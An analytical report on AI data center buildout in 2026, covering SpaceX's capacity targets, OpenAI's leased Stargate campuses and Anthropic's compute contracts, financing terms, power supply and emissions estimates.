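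SpaceX, which bought xAI, set a target of 10 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2027 on its first earnings call as a public company, and later raised the target to about 13 gigawatts. The combined company had an estimated value of $1.25 trillion at the time of the acquisition, according to a legal notice published by Earthjustice, and SpaceX raised $75 billion in its initial public offering in June 2026. It already rents computing capacity to other companies, including Anthropic.

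SemiAnalysis thinks SpaceX can do it. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, counted 3.6 gigawatts under construction at the start of November and identified more than 9 gigawatts in total. The new sites include Starbase, the Texas campus where SpaceX builds and launches rockets. In late October, Musk announced two more data centers in Southaven (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*).

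The best argument for the target is how fast Musk's companies build. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect one new building at Colossus 2 to take about five months and another, just across the state line, to take about four. Faisal reports from SpaceX's filings that the company brought two clusters of about 110,000 processors online in 91 and 64 days. SemiAnalysis predicted in September 2025 that Colossus 2 would be the world's first gigawatt data center. Fourteen months later, the site was at or near one gigawatt.

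But the scale is unprecedented. SpaceX would have to add 13 gigawatts in about a year and a half, an amount that Knuhtsen and colleagues compare to all the data center capacity Google has built since 1999. In Latitude Media's ranking for 2025, Amazon added the most capacity, 3.8 gigawatts, while xAI added about one.

SemiAnalysis has identified 9 gigawatts of data center capacity, which leaves up to 4 gigawatts of the target without a known site. It has found just over 8 gigawatts of power supply for those data centers. It says SpaceX often identifies the power supply after construction has started. This worked in Southaven because regulators let portable turbines run without permits and xAI accepted the legal risk. After the October rulings, another company or state might be less willing to try it. SpaceX may move some of the Southaven turbines to other sites, but all of them together would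 provide less than 2 gigawatts.

Money is another obstacle. At Epoch AI's rate of about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, 13 gigawatts would cost roughly $390 billion, more than five times what SpaceX raised in its public offering. The company would need very large loans or advance payments from customers. SemiAnalysis expects 10 gigawatts to bring in over $300 billion a year, which would make borrowing much easier. Cleanview's estimate implies only $100 billion to $120 billion.

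It is also unclear how much of the increase from 10 to 13 gigawatts reflects more capacity. SemiAnalysis describes it as an upward revision, but the second figure is 1.3 times the first, which is about the usual ratio of facility power to IT power. SpaceX could have switched from reporting IT power to reporting facility power, and SB Energy switched between the two measures in describing its Ohio campus.

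In 2027, SpaceX could finish the 3.6 gigawatts under construction if it finds enough chips and electricity, which would nearly match Amazon's pace in 2025. To reach 13 gigawatts, it would have to finish every project SemiAnalysis has found and several more that had no known location two months before the year began. For now, everything beyond the sites under construction is best treated as announced capacity.

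### On-site gas elsewhere

Many other developers now plan to supply their own power. Better Data Center Project counted 177 gigawatts of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centers in the United States, equal to about a third of the country's average electricity load. The group expects renewables to provide less than 20% of the energy from current proposals for dedicated power by 2032.

Few of these plants are likely to follow the Southaven model exactly, with dozens of portable machines and no permits. But the preference for equipment that is quick to install, though inefficient, has spread. Better Data Center Project found that simple-cycle turbines and engines make up 80% of on-site generation at the sites where Anthropic has contracted for capacity.

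It is unclear how much of the 177 gigawatts of planned gas capacity has permits or is already running, and the total is probably a poor guide to what companies will build. SemiAnalysis, which is optimistic about on-site power, expected just over 40 gigawatts of data centers to use it by 2028. That is less than a quarter of the planned gas capacity, even counting sites that use other fuels. At its peak in July, the temporary plant at Southaven was equivalent to 1% of the planned gas capacity.

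## OpenAI's leased campuses: Abilene and the other Stargate sites

Unlike SpaceX, which owns its data centers and much of the equipment that powers them, OpenAI rents nearly all of its capacity, much of it under a program called Stargate. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that it had secured more than 10 gigawatts in the United States, and in August it leased another 8 gigawatts in Ohio. The campus at Abilene, Texas, which has about 0.8 gigawatts of IT power, is the only Stargate campus known to be running.

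### Who builds, who owns and who pays

Most Stargate sites are set up like Abilene. A developer provides the buildings and power, a cloud company, usually Oracle, owns the chips, and OpenAI commits to pay for the computing over several years. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists seven US sites, not counting the later Ohio lease. Based on 2025 announcements, Oracle will own the hardware at five of them and SoftBank at the other two.

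Leasing spares OpenAI most of the up-front cost. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of Abilene at $31.2 billion, close to the $36 billion in revenue that OpenAI expected for 2026. The Ohio lease covers less, because it includes buildings and power but no servers. Nvidia estimates that each generation of its hardware there could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion, according to DataCenterNews.

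Other companies also handle much of the power supply. VoltaGrid holds the permit for the gas plant in Shackelford County, Texas, and the utility DTE Energy will supply the Michigan site. But in November 2026 OpenAI repeated a pledge to pay in full for the electricity and grid upgrades its data centers require, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*. OpenAI also promised financial assurances to protect other grid customers if it cancels or delays a project, and said its sites would draw less power when demand on the grid is high.

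OpenAI's losses if a partner failed would depend on the partner and the timing. In Ohio it pays only for completed capacity, so if the developer ran out of money halfway through construction, OpenAI would lose time but no rent. The delay could be serious, since Abilene took 29 months from the first land clearing to its estimated completion. If a developer failed after construction, the buildings would remain, and a new owner would have good reason to keep a paying tenant.

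A failure at Oracle would probably be worse, because Oracle holds the contracts and also owns the chips. Its five sites account for about 8 of the more than 9 gigawatts of facility power planned across all seven sites.

The partners also depend on OpenAI being able to pay them. OpenAI (2025) valued its main agreement with Oracle at more than $300 billion over five years, an average of more than $60 billion a year. That is far more than OpenAI's expected revenue in 2026, though payments should be lower at first and rise as sites open. OpenAI is counting on very fast growth to cover the payments. Stan (2026) describes a July presentation that projected OpenAI's revenue at $350 billion in 2030.

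The same presentation projected spending of about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 through 2030. In February OpenAI gave investors a target of about $600 billion, though the two figures may not cover the same things. Between May and July, expected cash losses for the period nevertheless fell from about $305 billion to $278 billion. Stan explains that spending can rise while losses fall because partners finance much of the construction. If OpenAI's revenue grows more slowly than planned, those partners will own expensive buildings and chips that their main customer cannot pay for.

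### From joint venture to brand name

OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025. They planned to invest $500 billion in 10 gigawatts of AI infrastructure in the United States. That is $50 billion per gigawatt, enough to cover the chips. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners* reports that construction at Abilene was already well under way, so Stargate started with a project that other companies had begun.

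In July 2025 OpenAI and Oracle agreed to develop another 4.5 gigawatts. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* reported a total of over 5 gigawatts under development, enough for more than 2 million chips. The partners announced five more sites in September, after reviewing over 300 proposals from more than 30 states. OpenAI put planned capacity at nearly 7 gigawatts, including projects with the cloud company CoreWeave, and expected to secure the full 10 gigawatts by the end of 2025.

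OpenAI did not reach 10 gigawatts of secured capacity until April 2026. According to its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), more than 3 of those gigawatts were added in the previous 90 days, which suggests that the total at the end of January was around 7. OpenAI reached 10 gigawatts years before its original 2029 deadline, but about four months later than the schedule it gave in September 2025.

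In January 2025, the 10 gigawatts meant infrastructure that Stargate's partners would pay for, but by April 2026 it included capacity from Amazon, which was outside the original venture. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* attributes 2 of the new gigawatts to Amazon, which had recently agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) describes the 10 gigawatts as signed contracts and Stargate as a "catchall brand" for all of OpenAI's data center plans.

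Hsiao (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing*, calls the Ohio lease the final step in a shift from building computing capacity to renting it. The shift is smaller at the campuses than this suggests, since OpenAI was always a customer at Abilene, where Crusoe was the developer and Oracle was supplying the chips from the start. The idea of a single venture financing the whole program has faded, but SoftBank still invests in OpenAI, and its subsidiary SB Energy is developing the campuses in Pike County, Ohio, and Milam County, Texas.

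Some projects have shrunk or stopped. The Decoder reports that OpenAI paused a British project because of high energy costs and dropped one in Norway. In September 2025, OpenAI expected a data center in Lordstown, Ohio, to be operational in 2026. Seven months later, Epoch AI could see some cleared land there but no large-scale data center construction. The Lordstown site is mainly a factory for servers and other data center equipment, and Epoch AI expects its data center to have a capacity of no more than 0.3 gigawatts. The town has banned future data centers.

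### Abilene

The Abilene campus has eight buildings, each with about 103 megawatts of IT power and room for about 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Epoch AI ranks it third among known AI data centers by IT power, after Colossus 2 and New Carlisle.

| Date | Buildings in operation | IT power | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | Crusoe's announcement and a satellite image |
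| December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | A state filing and satellite images |
| May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | Estimate from images and a post by Oracle |
| September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | Oracle's earnings call |
| November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | Estimate from the pace of earlier buildings |

The evidence for 618 megawatts is strong. On September 10, Oracle's Clay Magouyrk told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings to the customer. He gave no date for the other two. The latest satellite image, from July, showed them roofed but unfinished inside.

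Epoch AI estimated the opening date of the last two buildings by comparing photographs. In March, Building 8 looked about as advanced as Building 3 had the previous September. Epoch AI assumed that Building 3 had opened seven months after the September photograph, which put Building 8's opening in early November. However, Epoch AI's timeline does not count Building 3 as operational until late May, eight months after the photograph, and an eight-month gap would put Building 8's opening in late November. With either estimate, the full 824 megawatts was probably available by early December, some months later than July, when Epoch AI had once forecast that the site would reach its first gigawatt of facility power.

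The campus needs 1,154 megawatts of facility power at full load, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, which reproduces Epoch AI's data. That implies a PUE of 1.4. Electricity comes from the grid, which includes local wind power, and from a 360-megawatt on-site gas plant that could cover about 31% of the peak load. Two substations, rated at 200 megawatts and 1 gigawatt, could carry the full peak load if the grid could supply it.

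The gas turbines were probably most useful early on, because the larger substation was not finished when the second building opened in December 2025. Epoch AI considered the smaller substation sufficient for both buildings, but the buildings' IT power alone was 206 megawatts. At a PUE of 1.4, they would have needed almost 290 megawatts at peak, so the turbines probably had to supply some of it.

Fast construction has also caused resentment around some sites. According to Floodlight, minor air permits and nondisclosure agreements have left residents stunned when exhaust stacks appear nearby. In its November pledges, OpenAI said it would stop using nondisclosure agreements with local officials, except for narrow protections covering security information and trade secrets.

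OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts of facility power. By April 2026 it had decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft had teamed up with Crusoe on an adjacent 900-megawatt site, the same size as the expansion OpenAI gave up. That expansion may be the one OpenAI described in September 2025 as a potential 600 megawatts. If that figure was IT power, it would require 840 megawatts of facility power at a PUE of 1.4, close to the 900 megawatts later planned.

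Crusoe therefore found another customer for the land within months, while a total that had included the option would have overstated OpenAI's capacity.

### Stargate Frontier and its 620 gas engines

The Shackelford County campus, called Stargate Frontier, lies just across the county line from Abilene. Vantage Data Centers is constructing ten buildings there on 1,200 acres and gives the campus's capacity as 1.4 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that this will need about 2 gigawatts of facility power, because Texas summers are hot and the site's closed-loop cooling uses more electricity than evaporative cooling would.

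All of that power is to come from gas engines on the site. On November 19, 2026, VoltaGrid received a permit for 620 engines totaling 2,582 megawatts (Thomas, 2026, *Texas Clears the Way*). Its earlier permit allowed 210 engines totaling 709 megawatts, about 35% of what the finished campus needs.

The new permit allows a comfortable reserve. The average engine can produce about 4.2 megawatts, so about 480 engines could carry the full 2-gigawatt load. The other 140 could cover repairs and breakdowns, and losing one engine would reduce the site's capacity by only 0.2%. As at Southaven, the reserve would not help if the gas supply failed.

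VoltaGrid's timing was fortunate. In September, Governor Greg Abbott had told the state's environmental regulator to pause all permits for data center projects. Thomas (2026), in *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*, found that the regulator approved no gas plants for data centers for almost two months, then resumed approvals in mid-November. By then Abbott had lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a longer pause after she takes office on January 19. Hinojosa has said she lacks the power to stop data centers that already have permits, so a new pause should not affect Frontier.

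The permit removes one major obstacle, but VoltaGrid still has to install the engines. Vantage has promised to hand over the first building in late 2026. The tenant must then install and test the chips, so the campus will probably provide little computing before 2027. Epoch AI projects that Vantage will finish the campus in late 2028.

### New Mexico, Wisconsin, Michigan and Abu Dhabi

The figures for the three American sites are facility power. Oracle is due to own the chips at all three.

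| Site | Developer | Power source | Planned capacity | Latest known stage | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Gas fuel cells on site | 2.2 to 2.45 GW | Structural work on the main buildings, June 2026 | Late 2028, at risk of delay |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Grid, with 70% of power from solar, wind and batteries | 1.3 GW | Foundations, February 2026 | Late 2028 |
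| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Grid, supplied by DTE Energy, plus batteries | 1.4 GW | Foundations, March 2026 | Late 2028 |
| Abu Dhabi | G42 | Nuclear, solar and gas planned for the wider campus | 1 GW | Announced in May 2025 | First 200 MW due in 2026 |

The New Mexico campus, or Project Jupiter, is the largest of the four and the most uncertain. It is planned to run on up to 2.45 gigawatts of Bloom Energy fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026) reports SemiAnalysis's warning that gas supply problems could delay the project by one or two years.

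Epoch AI projects completion at the end of 2028, a year later than the date on a stormwater permit it found. It added the year to be cautious. If SemiAnalysis measured the delay from 2027, Epoch AI's projection already allows for one year of it. If SemiAnalysis measured from 2028, the site may not be finished until 2029 or 2030.

Epoch AI's projection of 1,750 megawatts of IT power probably comes from the size of the fuel-cell plant, since it is exactly 2.45 gigawatts divided by a PUE of 1.4. That leaves no spare fuel cells for maintenance, so the site's usable IT power will be somewhat lower unless it has another power source.

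The Wisconsin and Michigan sites have a simpler power supply but depend on utilities. The Michigan project is paying for a battery system to support DTE's supply and has met local opposition.

### Capacity from Microsoft, Amazon and smaller suppliers

Most of OpenAI's running capacity has come from outside the Stargate campuses. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts, of which Abilene provided 0.2.

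Microsoft is an important supplier to OpenAI. AIAIAI.FYI lists OpenAI and Microsoft as the likely users of two Microsoft campuses, Fairwater Atlanta with 636 megawatts of IT power and Fairwater Wisconsin with 369. The companies have not disclosed how they divide the roughly 1 gigawatt between them.

Amazon's 2 gigawatts is the largest known cloud commitment outside Oracle. In November 2026 a smaller cloud company, TensorWave, agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years, according to Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*. Uko (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also want facilities of 20 to 30 megawatts to meet current demand while the gigawatt campuses are late. About 40 such facilities, at 25 megawatts of IT power each, would match the planned capacity of the Michigan site alone.

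### OpenAI's total

OpenAI's latest overall figure, from April 2026, is more than 10 gigawatts secured in the United States. OpenAI did not specify whether this was facility power or IT power, and the partners have used both for individual sites. The seven original sites add up to about 9.6 gigawatts of facility power, counting Lordstown at its maximum. Amazon brings the total to 11.6 gigawatts, which is enough to account for the April figure. In IT power, the same total is about 8.9 gigawatts, so OpenAI would need another gigawatt or so from suppliers such as CoreWeave to reach the April figure.

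The next table uses IT power and adds the agreements signed since April. For Wisconsin, Michigan and Lordstown it divides facility power by 1.4.

| Source of capacity | IT power | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene | 0.8 GW | Energized, with 0.6 GW confirmed by Oracle |
| Six other original Stargate sites | 6.0 GW | Contracted, at different stages of construction |
| Amazon | 2.0 GW | Contracted |
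| Pike County, Ohio | 8.0 GW | Contracted |
| TensorWave | 0.5 GW | Contracted |
| Total | 17.3 GW | |

The total could be about half a gigawatt too high, because the Amazon and TensorWave figures may be facility power. It also leaves out Abu Dhabi, the Microsoft campuses, CoreWeave and any deals OpenAI has not disclosed. Nearly half of the total depends on the Ohio campus, where construction has barely begun.

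OpenAI had roughly 2.5 gigawatts energized and about 16.5 under contract but not known to be running. The first figure assumes that OpenAI kept all the capacity it had at the end of 2025, and adds the growth of Abilene from 206 to 824 megawatts. It excludes any new capacity from Microsoft, Amazon or others.

### Which sites can train models

Abilene is the only campus that OpenAI has publicly linked to a finished frontier model, GPT-5.5, which it trained there on Nvidia's GB200 systems. The model was out by the end of April 2026, and on April 22 Oracle had described 200 megawatts at Abilene as operational, so the training run probably used no more than the 206 megawatts of the first two buildings. In 90 days, at 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, all the chips in those buildings could have completed about 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations, more than the largest publicly estimated run. This is an upper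 limit for a run of that length, since OpenAI may have used only some of the chips.

With all eight buildings, Abilene has more than five times the 150 megawatts needed to repeat the largest known training run, but less than one gigawatt. Stargate Frontier and New Mexico should both exceed one gigawatt if their developers finish them as planned. Michigan would have about one gigawatt of IT power and Wisconsin slightly less. OpenAI could use any of these campuses for training or for serving users, and has said it wants the Ohio campus for both.

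The small sites are better suited to serving users than to training large models. A 30-megawatt facility with H100s would take about four and a half months to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, even if all 30 megawatts were IT power. Serving users is easier to spread across many sites because each request needs only a few chips. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) also describes an agreement with Nvidia specifically for inference, so some of OpenAI's future capacity is already meant for running finished models.

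## Anthropic's capacity, rented from several suppliers

Anthropic rents capacity from more than a dozen companies, whereas OpenAI gets most of its contracted capacity through Oracle and SB Energy. By October 2026, Anthropic's contracts covered about 15 gigawatts. It owns very little of the equipment. In the first half of 2026, it spent $482 million on property and equipment, while the leases it had signed but not yet started totaled $321.4 billion (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

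Those figures come from Anthropic's S-1, the registration statement for its planned share sale. It became public on October 26, and the company amended it on November 2 and 10. The filing includes contract terms that developers usually keep secret, such as when each side can leave.

### The main suppliers

The two largest agreements are with Amazon and Google. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Amazon would supply up to 5 gigawatts, mostly for Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. A month later Anthropic said its agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom was also for 5 gigawatts, for Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Tom's Hardware reports that about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity will come through Broadcom, in addition to 1 gigawatt that Google was due to deliver in 2026 under an earlier deal.

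| Supplier | Capacity | Start and term |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to 5 GW | Nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026; contract runs to April 2036 |
| Google, 2025 agreement | About 1 GW | 2026 |
| Google and Broadcom | 5 GW | From 2027; Google's hosting contract runs to July 2033 |
| Microsoft | Stated as a dollar amount | November 2026 to mid-2033 |
| SpaceX | Over 0.3 GW at Colossus 1, and more since | From May 2026 into 2029, with a 90-day exit |
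| AMD | Up to 2 GW | First gigawatt from the first half of 2027 |
| Fluidstack | $50 billion program, including sites in Texas and New York | First sites in 2026 |
| Nscale | About 0.46 GW in West Virginia | Six years |

Of the last three suppliers, AMD will supply chips (AMD, 2026). Fluidstack develops and runs data centers for Anthropic under a plan described in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025). Nscale, a cloud company, will rent Anthropic ready-to-use computing capacity for about $45 billion, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* (2026).

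The capacities in the table add up to about 13.8 gigawatts. Microsoft, Fluidstack and the later SpaceX agreements could easily account for the rest of the 15. But 7 of the 13.8 gigawatts, from Amazon and AMD, are "up to" figures, and some capacity may be counted twice because one contract covers the chips and another the building. For example, *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint* (Parekh, 2026) describes a campus in St. Francisville, Louisiana. The developer Hut 8 is building it, Fluidstack will lease and operate it, and Anthropic will bring Google's TPUs. A list of Anthropic's deals could include that site under both Fluidstack and Google.

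### New Carlisle and the rest of Amazon's 5 gigawatts

Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, is the largest site Anthropic is known to use. Epoch AI estimates that the campus had 910 megawatts of IT power in March 2026. Anthropic announced in April that it was using more than a million Trainium2 chips, which at about 800 watts each would need at least 800 megawatts. That is roughly consistent with Epoch AI's estimate if most of the chips were in Indiana.

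Amazon will need sites besides New Carlisle to supply the promised 5 gigawatts, because the finished campus is projected to provide 1,925 megawatts, less than 40% of the total. Amazon was due to add nearly a gigawatt by the end of 2026, but New Carlisle grew by only about 127 megawatts between March and October. Unless that gigawatt includes buildings that opened before the April agreement, more than 800 megawatts must come from other sites. Amazon added 3.8 gigawatts across its fleet in 2025, so it can probably build fast enough, though it has many other customers to serve.

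### Take-or-pay

Anthropic's contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft are take-or-pay, meaning they require minimum spending "regardless of actual usage" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports minimums from the November 2 amendment of $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Averaging each minimum over its contract's life gives a combined total of about $34 billion a year.

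If Anthropic bought only $80 billion of computing from Amazon by April 2036, it would still have to pay Amazon the remaining $30 billion, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. Anthropic can leave any of the three contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. It can also cancel parts of the Microsoft contract for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

These terms protect the suppliers' income better than Anthropic's access to computing. If Microsoft delivers a block of capacity late, Anthropic doesn't have to pay for it yet but still lacks the chips. Sean notes that Microsoft had already told investors in October that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was running late.

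Broadcom has a different safeguard. It told investors that Anthropic's use of the 3.5 gigawatts depends on Anthropic's "continued commercial success" (quoted in CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*). If its sales fell, Anthropic could lose some of its future capacity while still owing the cloud companies their minimum payments.

A fall in sales is a risk because Anthropic's customers can leave much more easily than Anthropic can get out of its compute contracts. According to Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut back with little or no notice.

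For now, Anthropic can afford the payments. It owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate ($17.0 billion for the quarter). It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice the amount due.

Some of Anthropic's funding comes from the same suppliers. Zinner describes an agreement under which Anthropic can request up to $20 billion more from Google, but Google can defer some of the money if Anthropic misses revenue targets. The financing could therefore be unavailable when weak sales make Anthropic need it most. Amazon provides its further $15 billion in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity.

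### What could fall out of the $900.9 billion

In the November 10 amendment, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, some running to 2045. About half, $451.6 billion, falls before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Hong gives the cutoff as the start of 2030, which would leave one year less for the same spending. The earlier cutoff would require revenue to grow faster but would not change the capacity Anthropic is buying.

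Anthropic may never owe a large part of the total. In the November 2 amendment, when the total was $895.4 billion, Anthropic disclosed that $213.8 billion, or 24%, came from conditional or terminable arrangements. Under the main conditions, described in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a supplier may first have to raise money, find a building or get a regulator's approval. Nscale, for instance, has promised only its "best efforts" to obtain financing, and $34.9 billion of the commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda cannot lease a facility. AMD's deal depends on pricing, financing and other terms.

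AMD and Nscale together account for up to 2.5 gigawatts, about a sixth of Anthropic's headline capacity. Nscale looks particularly exposed. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Adding it Up* that Anthropic's yearly payments would be about 23 times Nscale's revenue, compared with 1.5% of Amazon's. A company that small has to borrow nearly everything it spends on construction, mainly against Anthropic's promise to pay, whereas Amazon could finance its share without Anthropic.

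Only $4.3 billion of the conditional money is due in the year to September 2027, so failures in this group would mostly hurt Anthropic's plans for 2028 and later. The $4.3 billion is too small to include the SpaceX payments that either side could cancel by then, because four months of those payments at the full rate would total $12.4 billion. The SpaceX exit is therefore a separate risk, on top of the $213.8 billion.

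The $900.9 billion may also understate Anthropic's plans, because the obligations table excludes another $125 billion to $150 billion that the company expects to pay for TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031.

### Buildings before chips

Anthropic calls its newest way of getting capacity "Anthropic Direct". Partners find the land, arrange the power and run the data centers, while Anthropic leases the chips itself instead of renting a finished service from a cloud company. It signs for the building early and chooses the chips later. The first of these data centers opened in 2026.

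In August 2026 Anthropic also set up a company called Theseus Infrastructure with Macquarie Asset Management and the Singaporean fund GIC. Macquarie (2026) announced that Theseus would develop data centers and lease them to Anthropic under long-term agreements.

The approach costs less to start because construction is only about a third of a data center's cost. Anthropic can commit to the building first, then fill it with whichever of its four kinds of chips is available and cheapest. If chips become scarce, however, Anthropic could have gigawatts of capacity that count as energized but have no chips for training.

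Anthropic Direct also reduces Anthropic's dependence on rivals. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop their own AI products, and Anthropic warned investors that they could put their own computing needs first (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). They can also learn about Anthropic's business from the capacity it orders.

The Louisiana campus shows why Anthropic wants buildings early. It will draw 330 megawatts to provide 245 megawatts of computing, a ratio of about 1.35. Parekh cites investor and analyst estimates that opening it a month early could bring in at least $1.3 billion in revenue, compared with roughly $200 million for leasing the chips. That revenue estimate is probably too high for a typical site. At that rate, Anthropic would have needed only about 1.1 gigawatts to earn all of its third-quarter revenue, and it almost certainly had more. The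 estimate assumes the campus would be used only to serve customers, not for training.

### Twenty years of power for five-year chips

Some of Anthropic's power and data center agreements have initial terms of 20 years, with payments that rise every year. Its chip leases from Broadcom last five years, so a site could go through four generations of chips under one power agreement. Global Data Center Hub argues that the 20-year terms allow developers to finance the power plants.

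Several planned sites will generate electricity from gas, and Anthropic will pay for the fuel with no cap on the cost. Simple-cycle turbines burn roughly 10 million British thermal units (10 MMBtu) of gas per megawatt-hour, so a site drawing an average of one gigawatt would use about 88 million MMBtu a year. A $4 increase in the price per MMBtu would add about $350 million a year to the site's costs, or about 3% of what Cleanview thinks a gigawatt of AI computing can earn.

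A busy data center could absorb such an increase. The 20-year term is riskier because Anthropic would have to keep paying even if better chips or weaker demand left it with more power than it needed. A landlord could rent an empty data center to someone else, but a gas plant beside it may have no other customer. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a data center provider's power purchase contract, so it could owe money for electricity that another company agreed to buy.

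### Renting Colossus from a rival

SpaceX has become one of Anthropic's largest suppliers, although its Grok models compete with Anthropic's. The first agreement, in May 2026, gave Anthropic all of Colossus 1 in Memphis, with more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. By June, the arrangement covered about 325,000 chips at Colossus 1 and 2 for $1.25 billion a month, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Later agreements raised the price to about $3.1 billion a month starting in December, and the total to as much as $120.5 billion.

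SpaceX has not published how much capacity the higher price covers. If Anthropic paid the same amount per chip as in June, $3.1 billion would rent about 800,000 chips. At Colossus 1's ratio of roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, they would need 1.1 gigawatts, at least 70% of the combined capacity of Colossus 1 and 2 in November. But SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2, according to its prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026). SpaceX is unlikely to rent out that much of its computing while training a new model, so part of the increase is probably due to a higher price per chip or capacity at another site.

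Either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice after the initial periods expire in January and March 2027, so Anthropic could lose the first part of this capacity by early April and the rest by the end of May. Musk wrote that SpaceX asked for the short term. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily rent the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models.

Anthropic buys computing 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, so 90 days' notice from SpaceX would be far too short to replace a gigawatt. The gap could last 9 to 15 months unless another supplier had chips to spare. Paying customers would probably notice first. Anthropic immediately doubled some usage limits for its coding product when it rented Colossus 1, and losing the site could force it to lower them again. If it maintained service for customers instead, its researchers would have fewer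 chips for experiments and training.

PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, but the company has since disclosed the larger agreements, so the cost would now be higher. The exit right also gives SpaceX a strong position in any price negotiation, because SpaceX could threaten to leave when Anthropic had no alternative.

SpaceX also has much to lose. An unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, or about $5 billion. SpaceX needs hundreds of billions of dollars to reach its 2027 targets, and lenders will care whether its biggest tenant is staying. It would have little reason to stop renting to Anthropic unless another customer offered more or it urgently needed the chips for Grok.

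Anthropic may be the first to leave, because its short-term computing, which cost $5.0 billion in the third quarter, was significantly more expensive than similar capacity under its long contracts. Anthropic plans to replace this short-term computing as its own data centers open, and Cape Fear Advisors expects it to give up the SpaceX agreements first. An estimate of Anthropic's secured capacity can include Colossus until spring 2027, after which the arrangement depends on both companies wanting to continue.

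### Where the 15 gigawatts are

Better Data Center Project published a list of the data centers it could find behind Anthropic's contracts. The list ties between 5.9 and 9.6 gigawatts to specific sites, which leaves 5.4 to 9.1 gigawatts without a known address. The missing addresses matter less for Amazon and Google, which can place Anthropic's work anywhere in their large fleets, often without telling the public. AMD supplies only chips, so someone still has to provide a building and power for its 2 gigawatts.

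The study projects that about 2.5 gigawatts will run on gas-fired power generated on site. It gives this as a quarter of Anthropic's contracted power, which is correct for the 9.6-gigawatt total. The share is 42% if only 5.9 gigawatts are tied to sites and the gas figure is still right, or 17% if measured against all 15 gigawatts. The 2.5-gigawatt figure is therefore more useful than the percentage, and others can check it site by site using the published list.

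The study assumes that gas and coal plants will meet all of Anthropic's new demand for grid electricity. Wind, solar and nuclear plants usually already produce as much as they can, so when a data center connects, grid operators turn up gas and coal plants. This is a sensible way to estimate the short-term effect of new demand. It is less reliable for 2028, the year the study covers, because companies may build solar farms and batteries partly in response to that demand.

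On this basis the study estimates that gas will provide 87% of Anthropic's power in 2028 and coal 11%, and that emissions will be 32 million metric tons of carbon dioxide in its middle scenario. At the study's emission rates, that implies an average draw of about 7.7 gigawatts, or all 9.6 gigawatts running at 80% of capacity, so the middle scenario is closer to a high one. A capacity of 7.75 gigawatts, halfway between the study's two totals, would emit about 23 million tons at 70% average use.

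The study also compares Anthropic with Google, Microsoft and Meta, whose reported emissions reflect the average mix of plants on their local grids. Since Anthropic's estimate counts only the plants that respond to new demand, the comparison makes Anthropic look worse than it would if all four companies used the same method.

### How much is running

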